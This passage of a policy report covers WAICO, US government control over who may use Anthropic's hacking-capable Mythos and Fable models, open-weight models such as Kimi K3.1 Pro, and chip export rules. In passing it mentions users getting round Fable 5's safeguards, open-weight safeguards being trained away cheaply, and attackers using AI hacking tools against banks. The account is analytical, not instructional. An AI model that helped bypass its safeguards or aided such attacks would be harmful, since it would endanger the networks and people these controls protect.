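These functions leave each government to decide how much to contribute. For example, China's best-known open-weight models are available to everyone, including WAICO's members, because their developers chose to publish them. If those developers stopped publishing new models, or the Chinese government told them to stop, a member such as Zambia would have no right under the treaty to demand the next version.

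The agreement is even weaker on safety. Article 2 lists addressing AI's risks together as one of WAICO's purposes, but none of its six functions is testing models or reporting incidents. The closest provision is for sharing best practices, which is part of the function of aligning rules. If a Chinese developer discovered that its new model could break into hospital control systems, China could warn the other members through WAICO but would not have to. The agreement also covers only civilian AI.

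Some of WAICO's supporters say it will do more than this. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis by the Chinese research institute Zhongjiao, which says WAICO will coordinate standards for classifying the risks of large models, help members respond to AI attacks across borders, and run a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure in developing countries. Magliveras's account of how the organisation will raise money includes no such fund. The Council could create one, but developing countries can't count on it yet.

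Magliveras thinks that WAICO might one day issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. That seems unlikely under the present text, because governments that want an international body to bind them usually give it that power explicitly, and the functions he lists involve aligning, coordinating and building consensus. He also imagines the UN's Scientific Panel using WAICO's work to draft a legal instrument on AI, but the Panel's mandate keeps it from prescribing policy.

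### Three priorities and little delivered

According to SESEC, the first of WAICO's three stated priorities is capacity-building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. In 2025 Ma expected the organisation to start with guidelines, so the emphasis has moved from rules towards practical help. Most of the signatories probably wanted practical help, which is also easier to agree on than rules.

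The second priority, matching supply with demand, is the most distinctive. Suppose that Zambia's agriculture ministry wants a system that recognises maize diseases from photographs. It could send its requirements to WAICO, which would look for a supplier, perhaps a company already selling something similar in another member state. The ministry would save months of searching and might learn from the other country's experience. However, the agreement describes this service as matching "among Member States", so an Indian or French company with a better maize system may never hear of the request. China is the only member with companies that build frontier models, so Chinese firms will probably make most of the offers for anything that needs one.

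Third, WAICO is meant to support the UN by helping carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals, and its agreement calls for convergence with the UN process on AI governance. WAICO could also influence the UN, and Magliveras notes a suggestion that China will use WAICO's work to steer discussions there. The next session of the Global Dialogue, in May 2027, has to produce common understandings, and a draft agreed beforehand by 38 governments would have the support of a fifth of the UN's members. Those governments could not force the text through if the co-chairs sought consensus, but governments often end up negotiating over whichever draft arrives first.

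So far China has delivered little beyond the institution's legal beginnings. It has promised training places to developing countries, but these come from the Chinese government, and WAICO has no programme of its own to which a ministry could apply. Guo's statement in November described plans to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation with the Global South. It is too early to call the lack of projects a failure, since WAICO can hardly run any before its treaty is in force.

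### Who is missing

The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and all the members of the EU are absent from WAICO. American companies own most AI compute, the scarcest resource in AI, so WAICO's members cannot share much of it unless China provides it, and China is itself short of advanced chips.

Several large developing countries are also missing from the list of 37, including Bangladesh, Egypt, India, Mexico and Nigeria. WAICO's signatories do not closely match existing blocs either. Most have never been in BRICS, the group in which China, Russia, India, Brazil and South Africa work with newer members, although Magliveras reports a suggestion that WAICO is an offshoot of it. Seven of the ten countries usually counted as BRICS members are on the list, but India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates are not.

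Magliveras explains the absence of Western states mainly by the rules they already have, such as the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. This is not very convincing, because an organisation that imposes no rules on AI can't conflict with those rules. The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Georgia had signed the Council of Europe's convention nearly two years before it signed the Shanghai agreement.

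Rivalry probably explains more. By joining, the United States would help a competitor lead the kind of institution that Trump and his officials reject even at the UN. US allies have little to gain, since WAICO mostly offers what they already have. India has its own claim to speak for developing countries, having hosted the New Delhi summit, and it has a long-running border dispute with China. It may well prefer not to join an organisation that China founded and hosts.

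### An answer to exclusion

China's main argument for WAICO is that developing countries have had too little part in governing AI. Xi called WAICO a response to the Global South in his speech at the Shanghai conference, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution in the field. A November commentary in the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily argued that technology is advancing rapidly while governance is fragmented and badly under-represents developing countries.

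The list of members supports much of this. Thirteen African states have signed. By comparison, Kenya is the only African member of the network of testing institutes, and Senegal was the only African country in the Global Partnership on AI when it merged with the OECD's work. Countries such as Laos, Lesotho and Togo had no vote in either body. In WAICO they would have the same vote as China, and they have signed early enough to help write the rules of procedure and set the scale of contributions.

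China's complaint about fragmentation is harder to accept because WAICO adds another forum for small foreign ministries to staff. The UN's Global Dialogue already gives developing countries a seat, so WAICO has to offer something more to justify the extra staffing. Its best chance is to offer the practical help that the Dialogue does not provide.

Guterres's support is also narrower than it may look. Xinhua quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, which fairly describes its origin. In the same speech he said that no handful of countries or companies should govern AI. This criticises the present concentration of power, but it would apply equally to an organisation that one country dominated.

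### Chinese standards and suppliers

SESEC, which monitors standards, raises the main doubt about WAICO, which is whether it will be genuinely pluralist or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. SESEC leaves the question open. Most members have limited technical capabilities, and SESEC sees a resemblance to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of lending and construction abroad.

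This could happen without anyone giving an order. A standard might specify how an AI system records its decisions or exchanges data with other software. If a working group took a Chinese national standard as its draft, Chinese products would comply from the first day. If a government then required the standard in its tenders, European or Indian suppliers would have to redesign their products for a small market, and some wouldn't bid. After a few years the country's engineers would know mainly Chinese systems, and replacing those systems would be expensive.

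The text partly supports this worry. Aligning technical standards is one of WAICO's functions, and *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an announcement from the RCC, the post-Soviet states' communications body, lists it first among the main ones. The matching service is limited to member states, which also helps Chinese suppliers. However, members do not appear to be obliged to adopt any standard, and 13 of them could vote one down. Common standards also benefit buyers. For example, a hospital whose records follow an open standard can change suppliers more easily, whichever country the standard came from.

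The greater risk is unequal expertise. A vote protects a government only if it has people who can read a draft standard and see whom it favours. China can send specialists to every working group, but a small ministry cannot. Training could narrow this gap, depending on what the courses teach. Engineers who learn to test and compare systems from several suppliers will be harder to tie to one supplier than engineers who learn to operate a single company's products.

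Many signatories also have other partners. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Global Partnership on AI, Kenya helped found the network of testing institutes, and Kazakhstan has joined Pax Silica. These governments look more like buyers keeping their options open than members of a Chinese bloc. They would be among those harmed if WAICO's standards shut out Western products, so they have reason to resist such standards.

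American export controls or sanctions limit what Russia, Belarus and Iran can buy, and the leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in those countries. A Kenyan ministry that disliked the terms of a Chinese offer could ask an American or European company for another, but an Iranian ministry would have far fewer other suppliers, whatever WAICO's agreement promised about openness.

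## Who may use the strongest closed models

A foreign ministry can use a closed American model only if the developer accepts it as a customer and the US government does not object. Until 2026, the government mostly let the companies choose their customers. In June of that year, a letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for all customers worldwide.

### How access begins and ends

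Most users deal only with the developer's terms. A customer opens an account, accepts the usage rules and pays, and the developer can close the account for breaking them. Developers also choose the countries where they sell. For example, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not available in China, so a hospital in Shanghai cannot simply buy a subscription.

A developer that considers a model dangerous can release it in stages. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. The company published successive versions of the model and shared it with selected partners, which gave people time to study how others might misuse it. In 2026, developers release models with strong hacking skills to vetted organisations first. Some of these organisations receive a version with fewer safeguards, because a security team looking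 for flaws in its own software has to ask many of the same questions an attacker would.

Government clearance adds another check, in which officials examine the model or the proposed partners before the developer proceeds. Where the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can in principle go ahead without clearance. Export controls are mandatory. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company supplies a product to foreigners, and can seek penalties if the company ignores the requirement. The rules also apply inside the United States. If a company in California lets a French engineer see controlled technology, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to France.

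Any one of these checks can stop access. Even if the developer is willing to sell in Kenya, a bank in Nairobi that has paid its bills and followed the rules may still lose the model in an evening because of a US government decision.

### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company did not put it on general sale, but gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could repair their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners besides the company, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. All 11 have their headquarters in the United States.

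Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. It listed the model's price as $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) read and $125 per million written, so reading ten million tokens and writing one million would cost $375. A thorough search of a large program takes many such runs. A national power company could probably afford some of them, but it could not buy a place on the list.

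The programme grew on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations based in more than 15 countries. It also reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new organisations included suppliers of power, water, health care and communications, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

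That criterion favours companies that supply the whole world over those that serve one country. Only about 16 countries have more than 100 million inhabitants, so an attack on the electricity grid of Kenya or Portugal would not reach that figure within the country's borders. Smaller countries therefore benefit mostly through the software they buy. When Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a clinic in Malawi is safer as soon as it installs the update. But if Malawi's government has commissioned its own tax software, the flaws in it will remain until someone looks for them.

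### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on the same day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic intelligence, decides which models are above it.

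The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its unfinished model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and work with officials to select those partners. If a developer had a covered model ready on 1 March, for example, US agencies could have it to themselves for the rest of the month, the selected partners would get it in April, and the public would get it later. An allied government would get early access only if the developer and US officials chose it as a partner.

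Under the order, American public bodies at every level of government and operators of essential services, such as small banks, rural hospitals and local power or water companies, should get help with cyber defence. That help includes covered models where appropriate. The order does not mention allies. It expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed one under a different law.

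### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it shut down both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

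Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that the government feared users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic replied that the weakness it had been shown let users do nothing they could not do with other models on the market. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Their request carries some weight because they defend networks for a living, but at least one of their employers, Nvidia, was a Glasswing partner and had its own access at stake.

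Lutnick's legal argument was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that his department treated the model itself as controlled technology and its use over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of online software, reasoning that the customer never receives a copy. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, yet it required a licence for every foreigner.

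A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Because Lutnick withdrew the controls within three weeks, the courts may never decide whether he had the authority to impose them, and the department could try the same method on another company.

### Evian and the return of the models

For the first two weeks, American customers were as badly off as foreign ones. But *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, reports that the European Union lost access to Mythos within days of Anthropic offering it in early June, after weeks of negotiation. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but a ban on all foreign nationals covered its staff too. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign testers and allies weakens the shared evidence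 that governments would need in a crisis such as a global financial crash.

The G7 leaders met at Evian three days after the directive. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that, around the opening dinner, delegates raised with Lutnick the idea of an exemption for trusted partners. These countries or companies would be allowed to use the American models despite the ban. Reuters also reported that no European bank had yet received Mythos, even though experts thought such a model could make attacks on banks much more powerful.

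President Macron of France told reporters that he expected progress within weeks. He argued that wider access was in America's interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). This was probably the allies' best argument, since it appealed to American sales rather than goodwill, but it did not get them an exemption at the summit.

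The first exemption, on 26 June, went only to American organisations. Lutnick wrote that he had found suitable safeguards in place for "certain trusted partners", of which there were more than 100, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter listed them in an annex that Lutnick could change "at any time". The exemption also covered the organisations' foreign employees, so a French engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American bank but not at a bank in Paris.

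Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the US government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) adds that Lutnick could bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

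| From | Who could use Mythos | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2026 | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) | Not yet released |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, once they met the security requirements | Not yet released |
| 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | The public |
| 12 June | No customers for Mythos 5 | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 US organisations | No customers |
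| 1 July | Selected US organisations, with talks on others continuing | The public worldwide |

Export law no longer explained the delay in the last row of the table, because Lutnick had withdrawn the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the company was still coordinating with the US government about which other American and foreign partners to admit. A European bank was therefore waiting for a company and a foreign government to agree informally, and had no licence decision to read or challenge.

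The same document promises the US government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about misuse, and computing power for its own tests. Anthropic hoped this could be the start of a template for global coordination. For now, the US government would know much more about the next model than any of its allies would.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The government's role in choosing users grew over the summer. In July a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited two people who said officials were deciding which companies could use the latest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

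The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, around the deadline in the June order. Companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, but the administration does not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers, what its thresholds are or who the trusted partners are.

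*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. This fairly describes the pressure on companies, though not the law. A developer may refuse to take part, but it has seen the government take a competitor's two newest products off the market with less than two hours' notice.

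OpenAI had already accepted a similar arrangement. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this a short-term step towards a wider release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the process was not optimal. OpenAI also runs its own security programme, Daybreak, and offers vetted defenders special versions of its models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reported that the EU had one of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, while it was still asking for Mythos.

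Google was mainly a customer and collaborator in these events. As a launch partner in Glasswing, it received a rival's restricted model. It then joined Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft in drafting a common scale for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. Such a scale could also help foreign users, because a government that can tell a small weakness from a large one has less reason to shut off a model for everybody.

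Other governments kept asking for a role. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that the process should include trusted partners, so that countries could apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. Semafor reported that the US government had worried about Mythos going to a partner with links to China. The partner was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, so being based in an allied country was not always enough to avoid US concern.

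By early December 2026, neither the G7 nor the United States appeared to have announced a scheme to give countries trusted-partner status. Talks may well have continued in private. An EU delegation went to the United States in the summer to prepare a technology dialogue that was expected to cover frontier models. In the public record, however, "trusted partner" now mainly means an organisation that gets early access to a model under the American programme. The San Francisco Declaration of November deals with supply chains and protecting technology, and there is no sign that it promises early access to models.

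*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, October 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's testing institute could lose the early access that much of its work depends on, even if a developer were willing to give it.

### Why defenders might go first

The argument for a restricted first stage depends on timing. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. If a company repairs a flaw before then, attackers cannot use it against machines that have the update. The first 50 or so partners found an average of about 200 serious flaws each in roughly two months, so the head start gave defenders many flaws to repair.

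Anthropic says that checking flaws, telling the people responsible and writing repairs now take longer than finding the flaws. Giving the model to thousands more organisations at once might only add to the backlog, especially for volunteers who maintain free software. The delay also suggests that countries outside the programme need money and engineers for repairs as much as they need the model.

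A short list also makes misuse less likely, because the developer can check who the users are, watch how they use the model and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for such tiers, including that vetted experts can work with versions that have no guardrails. With a single version for everyone, the developer would have to choose between helping attackers and obstructing defenders. Anthropic concedes that Fable 5's newest filter blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so a security team that has only the public version would have some of its work blocked.

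It is less clear how much misuse the restrictions prevent. RUSI cites a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets. The group's own software and skill made up for a weaker model. RUSI also warns that focusing on the most advanced models can distract organisations from basic protections, such as proper login controls and defences against fraudulent emails. For a small ministry with one security officer, these measures are probably worth more than a place in Glasswing.

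### Secret criteria and no appeal

RUSI objects mainly to how the tiers are run. It asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and what someone denied access can do about it.

The NSA has a decent case for keeping its test secret. If it published the test, developers could train their models to score below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks worry the United States most. But this doesn't explain why the rules for becoming a partner have to be secret too. The government could publish who may apply, what security an applicant needs and how long a decision takes without revealing the test. A bank in São Paulo, for example, could then fix whatever disqualified it. Even American companies found the programme confusing in September, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

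A clause in the June order denies rejected applicants any right they could enforce in court. Such clauses are standard in executive orders, but here applicants have few other ways to challenge a rejection. A large American company can lobby Congress or call the White House, and France can raise the matter at a summit. Senegal or Paraguay would depend on an official in Washington taking an interest.

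A very large number of organisations are also left out. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the roughly 200 places in Glasswing by June would cover one in a thousand. Criminals tend to choose easy targets, so if American banks repair their systems first, some attacks may move to banks elsewhere. Repairs to shared software reduce this danger, but they don't protect software that only one country uses.

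Early access also has commercial value. RUSI notes that it can give a developer an advantage in winning government contracts, and that being named a trusted partner may itself be worth a lot. The companies best placed to demand open criteria therefore have a reason not to do so once they have been named trusted partners.

Anthropic stands between these two sides. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases if the process is set out in law, transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and it objected that the June directive met none of these conditions. That position seems about right. A delay of a few weeks for the public is easy to defend if everyone knows when it ends and how to qualify for an exception, but foreign users currently know neither.

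### What European law can obtain

The EU's AI Act is more open, because any developer can read in advance what the European Commission may ask for. RUSI cites Articles 91 and 92, which let the Commission demand information and documents from the developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts it appoints. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) similarly contrasts the classified American benchmark with the criteria published in the EU's law.

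| | US framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Executive order and an unpublished voluntary framework | Published law |
| Which models? | Those above a classified hacking threshold | General-purpose models offered in the EU |
| When? | Before release to other partners | Mainly once a model is on the market |
| What does it obtain? | Early testing and a part in choosing the first users | Documents and access for evaluation |

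However, the Act gives the EU a right to inspect models, which doesn't let a hospital in Warsaw use one to look for flaws in its own network. The law applies to models that developers offer in the EU, so it is of little help with a model that an American company keeps for American partners. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin until August 2026, so in the spring it had to negotiate for Mythos as any other customer would.

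RUSI reports that developers are also reluctant to give the EU's AI Office more than they must, because it is a regulator. If an American export order covered a model on sale in Europe, the EU could demand access that the US government had banned the developer from granting. The developer would probably obey the US government, because its staff and most of its computers are in the United States, and it might withdraw the model from Europe to end the conflict.

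### Countries outside the rich world

There is no public evidence that any organisation in a developing country received Mythos 5. Some may have, because Anthropic's June announcement did not name the countries of its 150 new partners. But rich countries alone could easily account for the "more than 15" countries. The foreign recipients and candidates identified in news reports, the EU and reportedly the South Korean telecommunications company, are all from wealthy places.

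Anyone in a country where Anthropic sells its products has been able to buy Fable 5 since 1 July, so a software company in Lagos can use the same model as one in London. The Lagos company still has to pay for it from a smaller budget, and it gets the version that refuses some security work. Lutnick's reserved power to restore the controls applies to both companies.

Anthropic says it intends to extend Glasswing's geographical reach much further. But the US government has published no procedure for a foreign organisation, such as a ministry in Dakar or Dhaka, to become a trusted partner. RUSI expects developing economies to look elsewhere if access stays this uncertain, and many of them already use open-weight models, which the US government cannot switch off.

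## Open-weight models and chip exports

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Since then, anyone with enough hardware has been able to run it without asking Moonshot, a US official or any forum. The hardware is harder to get. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and the US government tightened its rules on selling them abroad about two weeks after the model's release.

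### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. Using an index that puts models from different years on one scale, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model to match each open model's score and counted the days between the two releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. The lag grows daily until a better open model appears, and by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

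Developers may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the gap to the real frontier is probably wider. A single index also hides large differences between tasks. On a test of command-line work, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. But on a test of rebuilding whole programs, it scored 31.5% against 65% for a closed rival.

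The estimated lag of open-weight models is somewhat longer for hacking skills. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI found a gap of 6 to 7 months on its hacking index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). A lag of a few months could matter a great deal to a bank under attack, though it matters little to a tax office that wants to summarise letters.

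### What a ministry needs besides the download

Suppose a ministry with 1,500 officials wants to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines. The model has the same base as Kimi K3, which has 2.78 trillion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, that many parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each have about 2.3 terabytes, enough for the model and the conversations in progress.

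Each official sends 20 requests a day on 250 working days a year, which makes 7.5 million requests a year in total. An average request contains 2,000 tokens, and the model writes 1,000 in reply, including its reasoning. Two servers should be enough, although officials might have to wait at busy times. The table compares the cost of this setup with the cost of sending the same requests to Moonshot, at the prices in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). The prices of servers, electricity and staff are round-number assumptions.

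| Yearly cost | Own machines | Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers at $350,000 each, spread over four years | $175,000 | |
| Electricity: 30 kilowatts, with cooling, at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $39,000 | |
| Four engineers at $40,000 each | $160,000 | |
| 15 billion tokens read, at $2 per million | | $30,000 |
| 7.5 billion tokens written, at $10 per million | | $75,000 |
| Total | $374,000 | $105,000 |

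Owning the machines costs more than three times as much, even before the ministry pays for a building, spare parts and a generator. In return, its documents stay in the country and nobody abroad can switch the model off. The ministry would also need a few thousand real local letters and questions, with answers its own experts have agreed on, to test whether the model understands the country's laws and languages.

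A cheaper compromise is to use a model hosted by a company other than its developer. Because the weights are public, a ministry that falls out with one host can move to another. Outside hosting also helps when the developer runs short of chips. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*).

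Many jobs don't need a model of this size. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that fits on their phone and works offline.

### Chinese models abroad

Chinese models handled more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter by April 2026, up from under 2% in October 2024, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. Software developers use OpenRouter to send requests to many different models. This share is the best public sign of how fast Chinese models have spread, but a poor estimate of their share of all AI use, because it excludes people who use ChatGPT directly and companies that run open models on their own servers. Some of the popular Chinese models were also free to developers at the time, which would have increased their traffic.

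Open-weight models can cost less than closed ones even when they aren't free. ORF Middle East puts the price of DeepSeek's V4 models, released in April, at about a seventh of Claude Opus 4.7's. It argues that an open model can win customers without matching the frontier if it is good enough for most office work.

The terms for using Chinese open-weight models are becoming less generous. DeepSeek published V4 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. But new licences from some Chinese developers require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) of the US Congress. Such a restriction would leave foreign users with only the versions they had already downloaded.

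### The House chairmen's report

The committees' Republican chairmen published their report on a seven-month inquiry on 20 November 2026. Its three case studies were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one assistant handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day (Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026)).

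The chairmen found that American companies already use Chinese open models widely, that much of this use is hard to trace, and that the United States has no open model that competes on both price and performance. They also concluded that much of China's progress comes from copying American models. Federal investigators had found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers, which they could use for training. The chairmen see the free releases as a strategy, paid for partly by state funds and subsidised computing, to make other countries dependent.

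*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes recommendations that include an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

The chairmen compare the trend to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a model on an American server does not need to send anything to China, and Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer. However, a model can carry hidden flaws into every product built on it. A company also may not know which model its supplier used, so the chairmen are right that models are harder to trace than telecoms equipment.

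Their evidence is also relevant to access in other countries. Airbnb can buy any American model on general sale and still found a Chinese one worth using. A ministry in Dakar has less money and no assurance that the US government will not restrict its access, so it has stronger reasons to use a Chinese model. The chairmen propose an American open-weight programme to benefit American buyers, but it would also give that ministry another choice.

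### Weights that nobody can recall

The main objection to open weights is that a developer can't recall them once people have downloaded them, whereas it can withdraw a dangerous closed model or close criminals' accounts. Users can also train the safeguards away, and the House committees estimate that this costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

Moonshot tried to reduce the danger by removing hacking data from the model's training before it released the weights (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). This lowered the model's score on the company's own test of exploiting software flaws from 90.5% to 81%. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) still found the two models about equal on three new "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to break into, though neither completed the hardest range. Just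 under five months after Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5, a model with similar skill on these tests was available to everyone, including the attackers the restrictions were meant to keep out.

Some of the damage has already happened. In late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. It's unclear whether the attacker would have failed without it.

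Supporters of open models reply that users can keep their data private, adapt the model and build on something no provider can change or shut down. The Decoder lists these benefits, and AISI also accepts them. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June greatly strengthened the last point. Open models can also help the defenders whom Project Glasswing left out. For example, a bank in Dhaka can use Kimi K3.1 Pro to look for flaws in its own software.

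Open-weight models can be inspected only in part. Researchers can study the weights and test the model as often as they like, which is more than most can do with a closed model. But nobody can yet determine a model's intentions from its weights, and developers usually keep the training data secret. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires. ORF Middle East concludes that buyers are choosing between depending on a provider they can't control and depending on a model they can't fully examine.

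Governments can use the lag between closed and open models as a warning period. If a closed model can break into hospital networks today, a similarly capable open model will probably be free to download within about six months, and hospitals have until then to fix their systems. To get this warning, countries outside the network of testing institutes depend on AISI and others continuing to publish their test results.

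### Regional and national models

Some countries have built their own models from open-weight ones. SEA-LION, from the national programme AI Singapore, covers South-East Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai, Tamil and Burmese. AI Singapore trained the first versions from scratch in 2023, then switched to further training of foreign models, using Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and, from November 2025, Alibaba's Qwen. At its release, the Qwen version, with about 32 billion parameters, scored highest among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test of the region's languages. AI Singapore helped design that test, which measures the skills it set out to improve, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the model would do at coding or science.

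Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence launched Latam-GPT in February 2026 with partners across Latin America. It is based on the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, and the developers added regional texts to improve its knowledge of local history, institutions and speech. The first version cost only about $550,000. There seems to be little independent evidence of how well it performs, but Llama 3.1 dates from July 2024, so Latam-GPT is well behind the leading models in general ability.

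Both projects adapted an existing model cheaply, but they still depend heavily on whoever built the original. A Swiss public consortium took the more expensive route of training its own model, Apertus, from scratch on public supercomputers, and it released the weights, data and training code. The Swiss can therefore rebuild or correct the model without anyone's help, though few countries have a supercomputer to do this on. Mozilla also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, work that no foreign developer had a commercial reason to do. The licence leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them.

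### Who needs a licence for American chips

A ministry satisfied with a free model still has to buy or rent chips to run it, and US law may determine which chips it can get. The current rules date from 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. It also formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into tiers but was never enforced.

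Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains how the new rule sorts buyers.

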